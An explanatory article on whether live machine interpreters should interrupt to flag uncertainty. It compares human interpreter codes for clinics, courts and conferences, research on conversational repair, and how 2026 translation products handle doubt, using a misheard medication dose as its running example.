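# Should a machine interpreter interrupt to flag uncertainty mid-conversation?

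## What does a machine interpreter do when it is unsure?

A machine interpreter is a computer system that translates live speech in a conversation into speech in another language. Fantinuoli (2026), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, sets two conditions for the term. The system must produce its output in real time, with no chance to edit it afterwards, and it must serve a live exchange, such as a negotiation or a medical consultation, in which people take turns and want something from one another. Software that dubs a finished film also turns speech into speech, but it isn't a machine interpreter because it doesn't serve a live exchange.

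Human and machine interpreters translate either after each turn is finished (consecutive mode) or while the speaker is still talking (simultaneous mode). The interpreter's version of what a speaker said is called the rendition.

Some machine interpreters chain three programs. Speech recognition turns sound into text, machine translation turns that text into the other language, and speech synthesis reads the result aloud. Others use a single model for all three jobs. The translation company DeepL released one such model, Aure v2, in late November 2026. EconoTimes' *DeepL Launches Aure v2, Says Median Translation Delay Fell 50%* (2026) reports that the company credits the combined design with reducing lag. In a chained system, the speech recogniser may rate two words as almost equally likely but pass on only one, as plain text, so the translation program never receives the other. A single model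 can avoid that loss, but engineers then have no separate recognition step to inspect for problems.

### Why there is no time for revision

An interpreter has people waiting, so is less free than a translator of documents to look up an uncertain word, or to leave a gap and come back to it. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025), a review by Apple researchers of what speech translation could learn from human interpreters, gives some figures for their timing. In consecutive mode, interpreters start as soon as their turn comes and aim to finish in about three quarters of the time the speaker took. In simultaneous mode, they trail the speaker by two to five seconds on average, and listeners may think a pause of more than two seconds means the interpreter has stumbled or missed something.

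In simultaneous mode, the system must also commit to a translation before the sentence is over. DeepL gives the example of an English speaker in a meeting who says "I found it". The best German translation at that point is "Ich habe es gefunden", meaning that the speaker has located something. Then the speaker adds "frustrating", which makes the German wrong. In a caption, the system can rewrite the line, but this causes what DeepL calls flickering, where text changes while someone is reading it. In speech, the system can only add a correction after the listener has heard the mistake, and the next sentence is already arriving while it does so.

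### Four sources of doubt

Suppose a doctor and a patient are talking through a machine interpreter. At the end of the visit the doctor, half turned towards the keyboard, prescribes an evening dose that could be heard as fifteen milligrams or fifty. In English the two words differ by little more than the stress and a final "n", and the microphone has caught neither clearly. The system rates "fifteen" as somewhat more likely, so the patient, who speaks Spanish and hears only the machine, gets "quince miligramos" in a clear voice. Fifty would have been "cincuenta", which nobody confuses with "quince". An English-speaking patient might have noticed that the word was unclear and asked, but the translation gives this patient no sign of the doubt.

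The uncertainty here is about which word was spoken. Noise, accents and overlapping talk can all cause it, and asking the speaker resolves it at once, because the doctor knows which number it was. Asking "one five or five zero?" is much less likely to lead to a second mishearing than asking the doctor to repeat the number, which may produce the same unclear word.

A machine interpreter can also be unsure even when every word is clear. When a surgeon tells a patient, "You should be walking by Friday," the sentence may be an instruction or a forecast. If the target language uses different verbs for these, the interpreter has to choose. The surgeon can settle this too, if the machine offers both readings. If it only asks the surgeon to repeat what they said, it will get the same ambiguous sentence again.

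Sometimes the meaning is clear but the target language has no word for it. For example, a patient may come from a country without hospices and speak a language that has no term for them. Fantinuoli wants future systems to ask for a definition of a technical term when the stakes are high, and the doctor can explain what a hospice does. But the doctor cannot judge which of several rough equivalents will make sense to the patient, so the machine would have to ask the patient or give a short explanation instead of a name.

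The last source of doubt is missing context. Fantinuoli describes a business meeting in which somebody refers to "this proposal" and the system cannot work out which one. The speaker could answer that, but so could anyone in the room who saw which document the speaker was pointing at. With a camera or a better memory of the conversation, the system would not need to ask. With "I found it", the missing context is the rest of the sentence, so the machine only has to wait. Context can also suggest that the speaker misspoke. Sperber and colleagues mention a speaker who says "million" where everything around it points to "billion". A question would clear that up too, but it might embarrass the speaker.

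To ask a useful question, a machine interpreter has to do more than detect that something is wrong. It has to identify what kind of uncertainty it is dealing with and who can resolve it.

### From a guess to a full stop

Asking a question is only one way the system could respond to the blurred dose. The table below ranks the options by how much they disrupt the conversation, from least to most.

| Response | What happens to the dose |
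|---|---|
| Best guess | The machine tells the patient "fifteen milligrams" in its ordinary voice. |
| More general wording | "Take the prescribed amount every evening." |
| Omission | "Take it every evening." |
| Spoken hedge | "The doctor may have said fifteen milligrams." |
| Screen mark | The machine speaks the word "fifteen", and a caption shows the number in another colour or shows both numbers. |
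| Later correction | The doctor goes on to mention five tablets of ten milligrams, and the machine adds that the dose is fifty. |
| Question | The machine asks the doctor, in English, "One five or five zero?" |
| Stopping | The machine announces that it cannot interpret reliably and calls a human interpreter. |

A flag is a signal of doubt that asks for no answer, such as a spoken hedge or a screen mark. An interruption is any moment when the interpreter speaks on its own behalf and holds up the conversation, whether to ask or to warn. A clarification request is an interruption that asks a speaker to repeat, explain or choose between readings. An interruption policy is the rule, written or learned, for when and how the interpreter interrupts. The table ranks the responses only by how much they disturb the conversation. Human interpreters follow their own professional order for trying them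 rather than simply working down the table.

When a machine interpreter guesses, generalises or omits something, neither the doctor nor the patient learns that it was unsure. This can be harmless. Sperber and colleagues describe an interpreter who saves time by turning a spin dryer, a cooker and a vacuum cleaner into "electrical appliances", and most audiences can accept that. A dose has no such safe generalisation. "The prescribed amount" helps only if somebody has written the amount down correctly elsewhere, and it attributes to the doctor a phrase the doctor didn't use.

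Adding a hedge takes little effort, but its wording is easy to get wrong. Fantinuoli sketches an instruction that a developer might give to a language model working as an interpreter. It uses the speech recogniser's confidence score, which estimates the probability that its output is right, and a quality estimation score, which rates the translation without comparing it with a reference translation. If the confidence score falls below 0.75 or the quality score below 0.6, the model should paraphrase cautiously and add a brief hedge such as "approximately", or leave out the doubtful words. Fantinuoli offers this as an illustration, with thresholds that would need testing in each setting.

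Hedging the dose would mislead the patient. "Approximately fifteen milligrams" suggests a number close to fifteen, when the doctor meant either exactly fifteen or exactly fifty. The patient would also think "approximately" was the doctor's own word. Sperber and colleagues have a better pattern, "Speaker may have said 'revenue'", which shows that the interpreter is the one in doubt. But it would still give the patient only one of the two possible doses.

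A screen gives the machine an advantage over a human interpreter because it can display a warning while the speech carries on. The warning helps only if somebody sees it, and in a clinic it matters who does. A patient who sees "fifteen" marked in orange knows that something is doubtful but not what the doctor said. The doctor could resolve the doubt at a glance if the doctor's screen showed the English number the machine had chosen. A later correction depends on luck, because something else in the conversation has to expose the mistake before the patient leaves.

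### What the products of 2026 do

According to Fantinuoli, current systems stay in the top row of the table. When they have low confidence in the input, they typically output the most probable wording, regardless of the risk. The result sounds fluent but may mislead, and the listener gets no sign that the system was uncertain. Fantinuoli considers this a safety problem in medical and legal settings. A year earlier, Sperber and colleagues similarly wrote that existing systems could choose little beyond which languages to translate between and when to start and stop.

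Both papers base their arguments on the research literature and test no particular product, but the makers' own documentation largely supports their claims.

OpenAI's *Realtime translation* is the developer guide to gpt-realtime-translate, a model that OpenAI says "acts as an interpreter". A session returns translated speech and running transcripts, but the guide doesn't describe any way for the model to signal doubt or ask a question. For a call between two people, it recommends one session per direction, so the session that takes in a doctor's speech sends its output to the patient. If the model asked the doctor a question, the patient would hear it instead. The guide tells developers to have bilingual reviewers test names, numbers, dates and phone numbers, where errors are likely to do harm. It also tells them to let users know when the service is reconnecting, delayed or unavailable,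 but not when a translation is uncertain.

Google's equivalent is Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, which *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* announced for the Google Translate app, for developers and, in a private preview, for Google Meet. Google's developer guide, *Live translation with Gemini Live API*, describes a model that only translates. It accepts no instructions, so a developer could not give it even Fantinuoli's sample rule. It takes only audio, so it cannot use a camera for context. The silence that Google documents is a setting for speech already in the listener's language, not a sign of hesitation. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), lists shifting voices, difficulty telling similar languages apart and background noise that gets through as known weaknesses, but it mentions no way to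 tell the user when one of them has affected a sentence.

Apple gives its users a general warning about errors. A footnote to Apple's *Use Live Translation with your AirPods* states that outputs may be inaccurate and advises people to check important information, and *Use Live Translation on iPhone*, which covers translated calls, carries similar advice. The warning is accurate, but it applies equally to every sentence, and a patient who speaks no English has little way to check a translated dose. For noisy places, Apple suggests moving the phone closer to the speaker, which is good advice for a wearer who has noticed a problem, but the machine does not help the wearer notice one.

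The closest thing to a visible sign of doubt is a label described in DeepL's developer documentation. Its voice service marks each piece of text as either "tentative", meaning that more audio may still change it, or "concluded", meaning that it will stay as it is. An app could show tentative text in grey and concluded text in black. But the label only indicates whether the text may still change. A misheard "fifteen" can become concluded text as easily as a correct one, and the change from grey to black would, if anything, make the wrong number look confirmed.

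DeepL's handling of "I found it" qualifies Fantinuoli's description in one respect. To limit flickering, DeepL passes over the most natural translation of those three words and uses "Ich fand es", which still works if the speaker goes on to say "frustrating". This is a sensible way to deal with an unfinished sentence, but the reader gets no hint that there was a choice.

None of the four companies documents a mark or spoken phrase that tells users when the translation of a particular sentence is uncertain. A model might still produce a hedge sometimes, but a clinic could not count on it.

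Voice models can ask for clarification, so a general inability to ask does not explain the gap. OpenAI's *Voice prompting*, which is about voice assistants, recommends an instruction to ask for clarification when the user's audio is unclear. OpenAI's earlier *Realtime prompting guide* has a similar sample rule for speech that is partial, noisy or missing. The company leaves such an instruction out of its interpreter.

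In the OpenAI forum thread *Seeking guidance on building a low-latency AI-powered simultaneous interpretation platform*, a developer who posts as victor described trying the general model, gpt-realtime-2.1, as a conference interpreter because the translation model would not accept a list of customers' technical terms. The general model handled the terms much better, but it was less fluent, often waited before speaking, and behaved more like an assistant than a simultaneous interpreter. A reply in the thread explained that general sessions typically respond only after the speaker's turn has ended.

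That delay is a serious fault at a conference. In a doctor's office, the machine can work in consecutive mode, where an interpreter waits for the end of the turn anyway. A developer could build on the general model for that setting and instruct it to ask the doctor whenever it cannot make out a number.

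## What do the rules for human interpreters say about interrupting?

A developer who wants a voice model to ask about an unclear dose must decide when it should ask, whom it should address and how it should word the question. Human interpreters have had written guidance on these points since at least the 1990s. Under the codes for both clinics and courts, an interpreter who has not understood should ask. The codes differ on when the interpreter should not interrupt, and conference interpreters rank their priorities differently.

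### Health care

*National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), published by the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), sets out 32 rules for medical interpreters in the United States. The first is to render every message without adding, omitting or substituting anything. This excludes some ways of handling the unclear dose without interrupting. Saying "the prescribed amount" substitutes a phrase for the dose, and saying only "take it every evening" omits the dose. A guess breaks the rule only if it is wrong, but the interpreter cannot know that at the time.

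The remaining option is to ask. Under the same standards, interpreters get an explanation of an unfamiliar technical term before they continue, and if they have left out an important word, they correct the mistake as soon as possible. Before asking, they tell everyone present, in NCIHC's sample wording, "I, the interpreter, did not understand", and say that they are going to ask for an explanation.

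NCIHC surveyed 632 interpreters and 141 other people about a draft of these standards, and more than 90 percent approved of almost every one. The survey is good evidence of what the profession agreed on in 2005. But NCIHC only asked whether each standard belonged in the document, so the survey can't show whether patients are safer when interpreters follow the standards, or how often interpreters do so.

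NCIHC has since drafted a revision that leaves more to the interpreter's judgement. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* rejects the idea of "rigid rules to be blindly obeyed" and tells interpreters to choose whatever is most likely to lead to a good outcome in the encounter. Each standard comes with questions for interpreters to ask themselves. In *Prompts and Examples*, the first question about asking for clarification is "Am I fully confident I understand what was said?" The examples include asking someone to repeat a word the interpreter did not hear clearly, and asking a doctor to spell a drug's name.

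The draft also covers cases where the interpreter heard every word. In one example, at a family meeting about a dying patient, the doctor says "comfort measures only" without explaining. The interpreter asks whether this means ending curative treatment, starting hospice care or concentrating on pain relief. If the interpreter guessed, the family could hear about a decision the doctor had not announced.

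The draft is less strict than the 2005 standards about correcting mistakes. Interpreters weigh how much an error matters to the purpose of the visit and whether this is the right moment to correct it, instead of correcting it as soon as possible. If an interpreter gets the name of the pharmacy wrong, the correction can wait until the patient has finished describing a pain. A wrong dose might wait that long too, but the interpreter must correct it before the patient goes home.

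Under the draft, interpreters should be more restrained when they have understood but the doctor and patient seem to be misunderstanding each other. They should consider how the misunderstanding could affect the patient's care and whether the doctor and patient are already dealing with it, and step in if the two are making no progress. In an earlier version, NCIHC's *Supplements*, the question was whether the parties could resolve the problem themselves "if I simply continue interpreting".

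As of early December 2026, this revision is still a draft. NCIHC publishes it as the *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)* and tells people who commented, "Your input will help shape the final version". Its catalogue pages, *National Code of Ethics* and *National Standards of Practice*, still list the 2004 code and the 2005 standards.

*Ethical Principles for Healthcare Interpreters* (2017), from the California Healthcare Interpreting Association, tells interpreters to intervene and ask when they do not understand a term or message. It also advises against interrupting more plainly than any of the other medical codes. Unless communication is "seriously impaired", interpreters should preferably wait until the doctor or patient asks for help with a word.

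Waiting makes sense when a patient looks puzzled by "biopsy", because the patient can ask what it means. Waiting does not work for the unclear dose, because neither the patient nor the doctor has any reason to question it. CHIA's advice to wait comes at the end of a passage that covers both the interpreter's confusion and other people's. A developer who copied that advice into a model's instructions could end up with a machine that stays quiet when only the machine has detected a problem.

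The International Medical Interpreters Association (IMIA) rejects the idea of the interpreter as a "black box converter" in its *Medical Interpreting Standards of Practice*, which date back to 1996. It expects interpreters to manage the conversation so that nothing important gets lost, but to let the doctor and patient settle disagreements themselves. It also notes that interpreters who know both languages and the subject well can work without asking for much clarification. Frequent questions may therefore be a sign of a weak interpreter as well as a careful one, whether human or machine.

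These three sets of standards do not compete, since the Californian and Massachusetts associations signed a joint letter with NCIHC in 2005 adopting the national documents.

### Courts

In June 2026, the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, adopted its *Guidelines for Quality Interpreting in Judicial Proceedings*. They set out what judges and other judicial authorities should do, whereas the American medical standards set out what interpreters should do. Under guideline 6, the court introduces the interpreter at the start of the hearing and explicitly authorises them to ask for clarification, repetition or a slower pace. Guideline 8 repeats this permission and instructs the presiding judge to let only one person speak at a time.

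An interpreter can speak up in a clinic, but in a courtroom the judge controls who speaks, including the interpreter. Without clear permission, an interpreter who missed a word might hesitate to interrupt a lawyer's question.

In Guideline 10, CEPEJ tells courts not to expect interpreters to resolve ambiguous statements themselves, because doing so risks changing the meaning. The original speaker should clarify on the record, and the judge should ask for this where necessary. In one of CEPEJ's examples, a witness points at a photograph and says, "It happened right there." The judge asks the witness to describe the location in words. The witness answers that it happened at the entrance to the parking area, and the interpreter translates the answer.

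CEPEJ also wants interpreters to preserve hesitations, false starts and contradictions, since these may matter as evidence. It notes that people in court sometimes speak vaguely for strategic reasons. If the other language allows the same vagueness, the interpreter can keep it without asking. But sometimes the other language requires a detail the witness didn't give. When an English-speaking witness says "my cousin was driving", a Spanish interpreter has to choose between "primo", a male cousin, and "prima", a female one. The interpreter then needs to tell the court, so that the witness can say which is correct.

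Even in court, an interpreter may have to wait to ask a question. CEPEJ describes an asylum hearing in which the applicant tells the whole story without a break while the interpreter works simultaneously through headsets, and clarifications come afterwards. CEPEJ also advises courts to give interpreters the main documents in advance, partly because preparation reduces interruptions.

### Conferences

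For conferences, Sperber and colleagues draw on a 2002 handbook by the interpreter Roderick Jones. Conference interpreters first try to be accurate. If they miss a minor detail, they replace it with something more general. If they miss an important detail, they ask the speaker or admit to the audience that they missed it. If they fail repeatedly, they warn the audience that the interpretation has become unreliable, or refuse to go on.

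This sequence lets interpreters generalise before they ask, which NCIHC's first standard would not permit. It also makes the choice depend on how much the missing detail matters, not only on how unsure the interpreter is. An interpreter may have no idea which hotel the speaker named and still have no good reason to interrupt the speech.

Conference interpreters may also add "ladies and gentlemen" at the start of a speech, even if the speaker did not say it, so that listeners know the sound is working. If the speaker makes an obvious slip, Jones advises the interpreter to correct it silently or signal doubt without embarrassing the speaker. If the interpreter simply translates the slip, the audience may think the interpreter made the mistake and lose trust.

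### Why the settings differ

When a speaker says "million" but evidently means "billion", a conference interpreter can say "billion" and carry on. In court, the wrong figure may be a slip, a lie or a sign that the witness does not know the accounts. If the interpreter corrected it, the judge would lose the chance to find out which. The court interpreter should say "million" and leave the lawyers to ask about it.

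If a doctor says "grams" instead of "milligrams", repeating the word exactly would satisfy the accuracy standard but could endanger the patient. A silent correction would usually be right, but the interpreter would be making a medical decision without the doctor's knowledge. The sensible course is to ask the doctor. The 2005 standards also allow interpreters to speak out to protect someone from serious harm, and NCIHC gives the example of a life-threatening allergy that staff have overlooked.

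The rules differ partly because a court relies on the record of what a witness said, and an appeal court may examine it later, so the record needs to include both the interpreter's doubt and how it was resolved. Most conference audiences only need to follow the argument.

Interrupting is also harder when the interpreter can't easily reach the speaker. A simultaneous interpreter at a conference typically sits in a soundproofed booth with a microphone that feeds the audience's earphones. To ask the speaker a question, the interpreter would have to stop the event for the whole room, and would miss the next sentence while trying. In a clinic, the doctor is usually within earshot and turns are short, so a question takes a few seconds and delays only the people who need the answer.

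A machine interpreter that followed conference practice everywhere would therefore do harm in a clinic or a court, where its silent corrections and generalisations would look like accurate interpreting. The developer needs to know where people will use the system before choosing its rules.

### How interpreters should phrase an interruption

Interpreters normally speak in the first person. If the doctor says "I want to see you in a week," the interpreter also says "I", meaning the doctor. An interpreter who then says "I didn't hear that" may leave the patient thinking the doctor didn't hear. To avoid this, interpreters refer to themselves as "the interpreter". CHIA suggests opening with "The interpreter would like to say…", and *Recommended Interpreting Procedures* (2017) prescribes "May the interpreter have a repetition, please?"

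The interpreter also has to tell both sides what is happening, which CHIA calls transparency. Without it, the patient hears the doctor and interpreter exchange several sentences in English and can only guess what they are discussing. CEPEJ similarly warns against side conversations in court because they give some people information that others lack.

The interpreter asks whoever said the unclear words. If the doctor's dose was unclear, the interpreter might say in English, "The interpreter did not hear the number clearly. Was it one five or five zero?" The interpreter then tells the patient in Spanish that they are checking the dose with the doctor, and gives the patient the answer once the doctor replies. Counting the doctor's reply, one unclear word adds four short turns to the conversation.

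A warning at the start makes interruptions less surprising. CHIA tells interpreters to explain before the visit that they may need to intervene for clarification. NCIHC's draft says that interpreters who don't know a patient's regional variety of the language well should warn in advance that they may have to ask for clarification more often, if no better-matched interpreter is available.

The draft also describes a way to check meaning without asking an open question. When someone speaking a second language may not have said what they meant, the interpreter can translate the sentence back to them for confirmation. Suppose a Spanish-speaking patient tells the doctor in English "I am constipated" but means a blocked nose, for which the Spanish word is "constipado". The patient would notice the mistake immediately on hearing the sentence in Spanish.

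*Recommended Interpreting Procedures* also tells interpreters to sound "self-assured and poised". Interpreters who do give listeners few vocal clues about which words they were unsure of, so they have to state their doubts openly. A machine's synthetic voice creates the same problem.

### Which reasons apply to a machine?

Some reasons for interrupting come from the limits of the human body. CHIA states that "Interpreters are not machines" in a passage about stress. It recommends two interpreters for any interaction longer than 45 minutes, and a 10- to 15-minute break after an hour of continuous work. NCIHC and CEPEJ also treat fatigue as a threat to accuracy. A machine does not tire, so it doesn't need to stop for this reason. Sperber and colleagues likewise leave aside techniques that exist only to help interpreters cope with exhaustion or mental overload.

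Human interpreters ask speakers to pause partly because they can't remember a five-minute answer without notes or a break. A machine can store that answer word for word, but the listener has limits too. In its draft, NCIHC asks interpreters to consider whether people are hearing their own language often enough to stay engaged. A patient who sits through five minutes of English before hearing any Spanish has little chance to object or ask about something near the beginning. A machine may still need to ask a doctor to pause for the patient's sake.

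The machine's memory could also make it better at waiting to ask questions. In CEPEJ's asylum hearing, a human interpreter has to remember every doubtful point until the applicant finishes. A machine could save each one with the original recording, remove any the applicant later clears up, and ask about the rest at the end.

Bad sound affects both human and machine interpreters. Under NCIHC's draft, remote interpreters ask someone to move the device or close the door to a noisy corridor. A machine could do the same, and asking early might prevent many later questions about single words.

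The reason for asking about the dose applies equally to a machine, because only the doctor knows which number they meant. The reason for transparency also applies, because the doctor and patient can't check a machine any better than they can check a human interpreter. IMIA notes that the interpreter is often the only one present who understands both languages, which gives the interpreter great power over the conversation.

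Transparency may be harder for a machine. Sperber and colleagues suggest that a system could copy each speaker's voice to show whom it is translating. If it then asked its own question in the doctor's voice, the patient would think the doctor was asking. The system would need a distinct voice for its own remarks. It would also need to reach both people, which OpenAI's one-way sessions do not provide for. However, a machine with a screen could save a turn by asking the doctor aloud while showing the patient a written explanation.

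CHIA advises interpreters to wait, and NCIHC advises them to let people sort out their own misunderstandings. Both assume the interpreter can see a frown or a blank look. A system that only receives sound will miss most of these signs, so it cannot judge well whether a conversation has gone wrong. The doctor and patient can see each other's faces, so there is good reason to have such a machine interrupt only about its own doubts and leave other misunderstandings to the people in the room.

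The codes give developers little help in deciding how much doubt justifies an interruption. NCIHC wants interpreters to be "fully confident", but a speech recogniser rarely assigns complete certainty to a word, so a machine that followed this standard literally would interrupt constantly. Human interpreters can apply the standard without putting a number on it, but if a machine works from confidence scores, someone has to choose the score below which it interrupts.

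## How do people repair misunderstandings in conversation?

People who share a language also mishear and misunderstand each other. They usually fix the problem within seconds, without a written rule for how much doubt justifies a question. Researchers who study recorded talk use the term "repair" for the steps people take to fix problems of hearing, speaking or understanding in conversation. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) explains how repair works, using tapes of everyday talk.

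"The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation" (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) uses the term "repair" rather than "correction" because many of its cases involve no mistake, such as when a speaker stops to search for a friend's surname. People also let many real mistakes pass without comment. In one recording, a cosmetics saleswoman mixes up singulars and plurals while describing two perfumes, and the customer just says "uh huh". The customer had understood the offer, so there was no reason to stop. A machine interpreter that asked about every slip it detected would interrupt far more often than people do.

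### Why speakers fix their own words

A repair needs someone to signal the problem and someone to fix it. Most often the speaker does both right away. One speaker in the recordings says that more people will come if they don't feel obliged "to sell", then immediately changes this to "to buy".

When the listener signals a problem, the speaker still usually fixes it, even if the listener knows the correction. In one exchange, Ken says he likes "that waiter over there". Al says, "Wait-er?", and Ken replies, "Waitress, sorry." Al then says, "That's better," which shows that Al already knew the right word.

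Timing partly explains this. Speakers get the first chances to repair what they say, during the sentence and just after it. Listeners rarely break in before the end, and Schegloff and colleagues found that they often wait slightly longer than they need to, which gives the speaker another chance. A listener who understands a sentence well enough to correct it could also answer it, so a correction tends to sound like disagreement. People who do correct someone else often phrase it as a guess. In one recording, friends are listening to pigeons when a man mistakenly says, "Quail, I think."

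Leaving the repair to the speaker also saves work. Clark and Brennan (1991) point out in *Grounding in Communication* that a listener who supplies the repair needs extra turns, and the speaker still has to accept it.

The listener's short wait matters for a machine in consecutive mode, because the machine speaks next. If it starts translating the instant the doctor stops, the doctor loses that chance to say "sorry, fifty". If it waited a little longer after a number, it would sometimes not need to ask a question.

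### Three ways to signal trouble

A listener who did not catch the dose a doctor just mentioned could say "Huh?", "How many?" or "Fifteen?" From "Huh?", the open format, the doctor learns only that something went wrong and will probably repeat the whole sentence. With "How many?", the listener asks about one part and shows that they caught the rest. With "Fifteen?", the listener makes a guess that the doctor only has to confirm or correct.

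In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues looked for these formats in 12 languages from eight language families, including English, Mandarin, Russian, Lao, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. They filmed families and friends talking informally, often while eating, cooking or playing games. In 48.5 hours of conversation, listeners signalled trouble 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes. All 12 languages had the three formats, which on average covered 92 percent of cases.

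People in every language also used the most specific format they could. The researchers estimated a 39 percent chance that a listener would use the open format when nothing in particular was interfering. The chance rose to 78 percent with background noise, and to 76 percent when talk overlapped or the listener was busy with something else. If a first attempt at repair failed, the chance of using the open format on the next attempt fell below 20 percent. Schegloff and colleagues give an example of a listener growing more specific. On hearing that somebody's cousin teaches "there", the listener asks "Where?", then "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?"

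Listeners put in more effort when they are specific about the problem, since "Huh?" is easier to produce than a good guess, but this reduces the total effort for the two people. On average, the listener's signal and the speaker's fix were together about as long as the turn that had caused the trouble.

A machine interpreter that can only say "Please repeat that" is therefore limited to a format that people use mostly when noise or distraction leaves them little choice. If it has recognised everything except the number, it should make that clear. But the most specific format is not always the safest, because a doctor who answers "yes" to "Fifteen?" may have heard "Fifty?". This is another reason to read out the digits.

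At one repair every 1.4 minutes, friends would stop to fix something ten or eleven times in a quarter of an hour. This suggests that people tolerate small interruptions well, but it doesn't establish how often a machine interpreter should interrupt. The rate comes from relaxed talk among people who knew each other and shared a language. In that setting, "huh?" takes one syllable, and the person who has to answer it hears it directly.

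### How much understanding is enough?

Clark and Brennan describe conversation as a joint effort to establish that each person has understood the other. They call this grounding. Perfect understanding would take forever, so people aim for understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which varies with what they are doing.

A listener's silence is weak evidence of understanding, because a person who has misunderstood may not know it. Speakers therefore look for positive signs, such as the listener saying "uh huh", continuing to look at them, or replying in a way that fits. When exact words matter, listeners often repeat them. Clark and Brennan cite a study of British telephone directory enquiries in which callers repeated the number back more than 70 percent of the time. They also quote an exchange in which one person gives an address as "forty-nine Skipton Place", the other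 repeats "Forty-one", and the first replies "Nine, nine." The listener gave no sign of doubt, and the mistake was caught only because people habitually read addresses back.

That example is a problem for any policy that relies only on the machine's uncertainty to decide when to interrupt. If the machine gives a wrong translation a high confidence score, it won't interrupt to check it. Routinely reading back doses would catch some of these errors.

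Grounding also becomes less reliable when speakers rely on an interpreter. Suppose the patient hears "quince miligramos" and nods. In a shared language, the nod would be good evidence that the patient had understood the doctor. Here it shows that the patient understood the machine's Spanish sentence, but the doctor can't tell from it whether the translation was right.

A read-back can close this gap if it reaches the original speaker. If the patient repeats "quince miligramos" and the machine translates that into English, the doctor has a chance to notice that the dose is wrong. The machine should also show "15" on a screen in case the doctor mishears it.

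### Repair with an interpreter in the middle

In ordinary conversation, people hear each other's hesitations and can tell who is having difficulty. *Some Thoughts on Repair in Interpreter-mediated Asylum Interviews* (Wadensjö, 2025) examines what happens when they can't. Wadensjö and two colleagues recorded and transcribed eight asylum interviews in Sweden, all with trained and certified interpreters, and the article analyzes three short passages line by line. Three passages are too few to show how often repairs go wrong, but they show in detail how it happens.

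In one interview, a man whom Wadensjö calls Ivan explains in Russian that the authorities in Kazakhstan accuse him of provoking hatred between the Uighurs and the Chinese. He breaks off and starts again. The interpreter also repeats herself in Swedish, changing "the ethnic groups" to "ethnic groups". An officer who knows no Russian cannot tell whether Ivan was unsure of his story or the interpreter was unsure of her Swedish. The difference could affect the case, because officers look for inconsistencies in applicants' accounts.

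Then the interpreter loses a word and asks Ivan in Russian, "between the Uighurs and?" It is a good question, short and specific, and she asks it at the first opportunity. Ivan answers, "and the Chinese, these", and is about to say which Chinese he means. But the interpreter has the word she needed, so she returns to Swedish to finish her sentence. Ivan adds that they live in Xinjiang while she is already checking that "the Chinese" was correct. The written record omits Xinjiang, and Ivan does not notice the omission when he later has a chance to review the record with his lawyer.

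When two people share a language, the one who asked a question usually shows the other what they have understood. The listener who suggested Manhattan, for example, ended with "Oh, in Columbia." Ivan got no such confirmation in Russian when he answered, because the interpreter's next words were in Swedish, so he could not tell what she had kept and what she had missed. A machine that asks a question should therefore let the speaker finish, even if it already has the missing word, and then translate everything the speaker added.

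In another passage, Michail, who is from Ukraine, has been talking about a military base and about "ATO", the abbreviation Ukrainians used for their military defence operation in the years after 2014. The officer, who has been typing, misses the end and asks the interpreter, "wait what did you say now at the end there". This "you" could mean the interpreter or Michail. The interpreter takes it to mean both and asks Michail in Ukrainian to repeat what he said. She does not pass on the officer's explanation about typing, so Michail cannot know that the problem was the officer's typing rather than his own account.

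After a short silence, the interpreter offers Michail a version herself. She says the base was in one place, "but ATO was mainly in Charkiv, yes?" He says yes, and she repeats this in Swedish, leaving out the words "we took part in ATO", which were in her earlier Swedish rendition. When the officer then asks about "ATO", she answers on her own that it means "anti-terrorist operation", and the officer writes down "anti-terror organization".

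Wadensjö credits the interpreter with keeping Michail involved in an exchange he would otherwise have been shut out of. But neither man could easily tell which words were Michail's and which were the interpreter's. Wadensjö reports that Jan Svennevig and Jessica Hansen found a similar ambiguity in medical encounters with interpreters on video. It could be unclear whether someone was asking the interpreter or the other party to repair something, and people sometimes signaled trouble later than they would in ordinary talk.

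When a doctor says "What did you say?", a machine interpreter has to work out whether the doctor didn't hear its English or heard it but found it strange. If the doctor didn't hear, the machine only has to repeat its last sentence. If the doctor found the sentence strange, the patient needs to hear the question. A machine that always translated the question would bother the patient whenever noise kept the doctor from hearing, while one that always repeated itself would keep the patient from explaining.

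In the third passage, an interpreter works by telephone, without video, for an applicant called Samuel who speaks in long stretches full of names and dates. The interpreter follows the professional advice almost exactly. He refers to himself as "the interpreter", tells the officer in Swedish what he is about to do, asks Samuel in English to stop after each sentence, and then asks him to repeat what he just said. He has to make the same request many times during the interview, while Samuel repeats and rephrases himself more and more, giving him more to translate. The requests may not have caused this, but they did not solve the problem, and an interpreter whose request keeps failing needs to try something else.

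Interpreters can also start a repair without speaking, by visibly showing that they are having trouble. Hansen (2022), in *Recruiting Repair*, found this in video recordings of hospital encounters in Norway, where qualified interpreters worked over a video link. But the link complicated how the other people perceived these displays. A doctor might notice an interpreter's puzzled face at once if they were in the same room, but miss it on a monitor while looking at the patient. The doctor could miss a warning on a machine interpreter's screen in the same way.

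### When the interpreter takes over the questions

Interpreters sometimes ask for clarification and then conduct part of the interview themselves. Bolden (2000), in *Toward understanding practices of medical interpreting*, analysed two recorded consultations at a hospital in the American Midwest. The same staff interpreter, who had some professional training, worked with both patients, who spoke Russian and had chest pain.

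The doctor asks a patient, a man of about 65, whether he has a problem with chest pain. The patient hesitates, then says that it does happen sometimes. Without translating the answer, the interpreter asks him in Russian, "Once a week, once every two weeks?" The patient rejects both and says that it depends on "the circumstances of life". The interpreter presses him to say whether those circumstances cause the pain once a week or more often. The patient replies, "Sometimes more often," and the interpreter tells the doctor, "Once or twice a week maybe."

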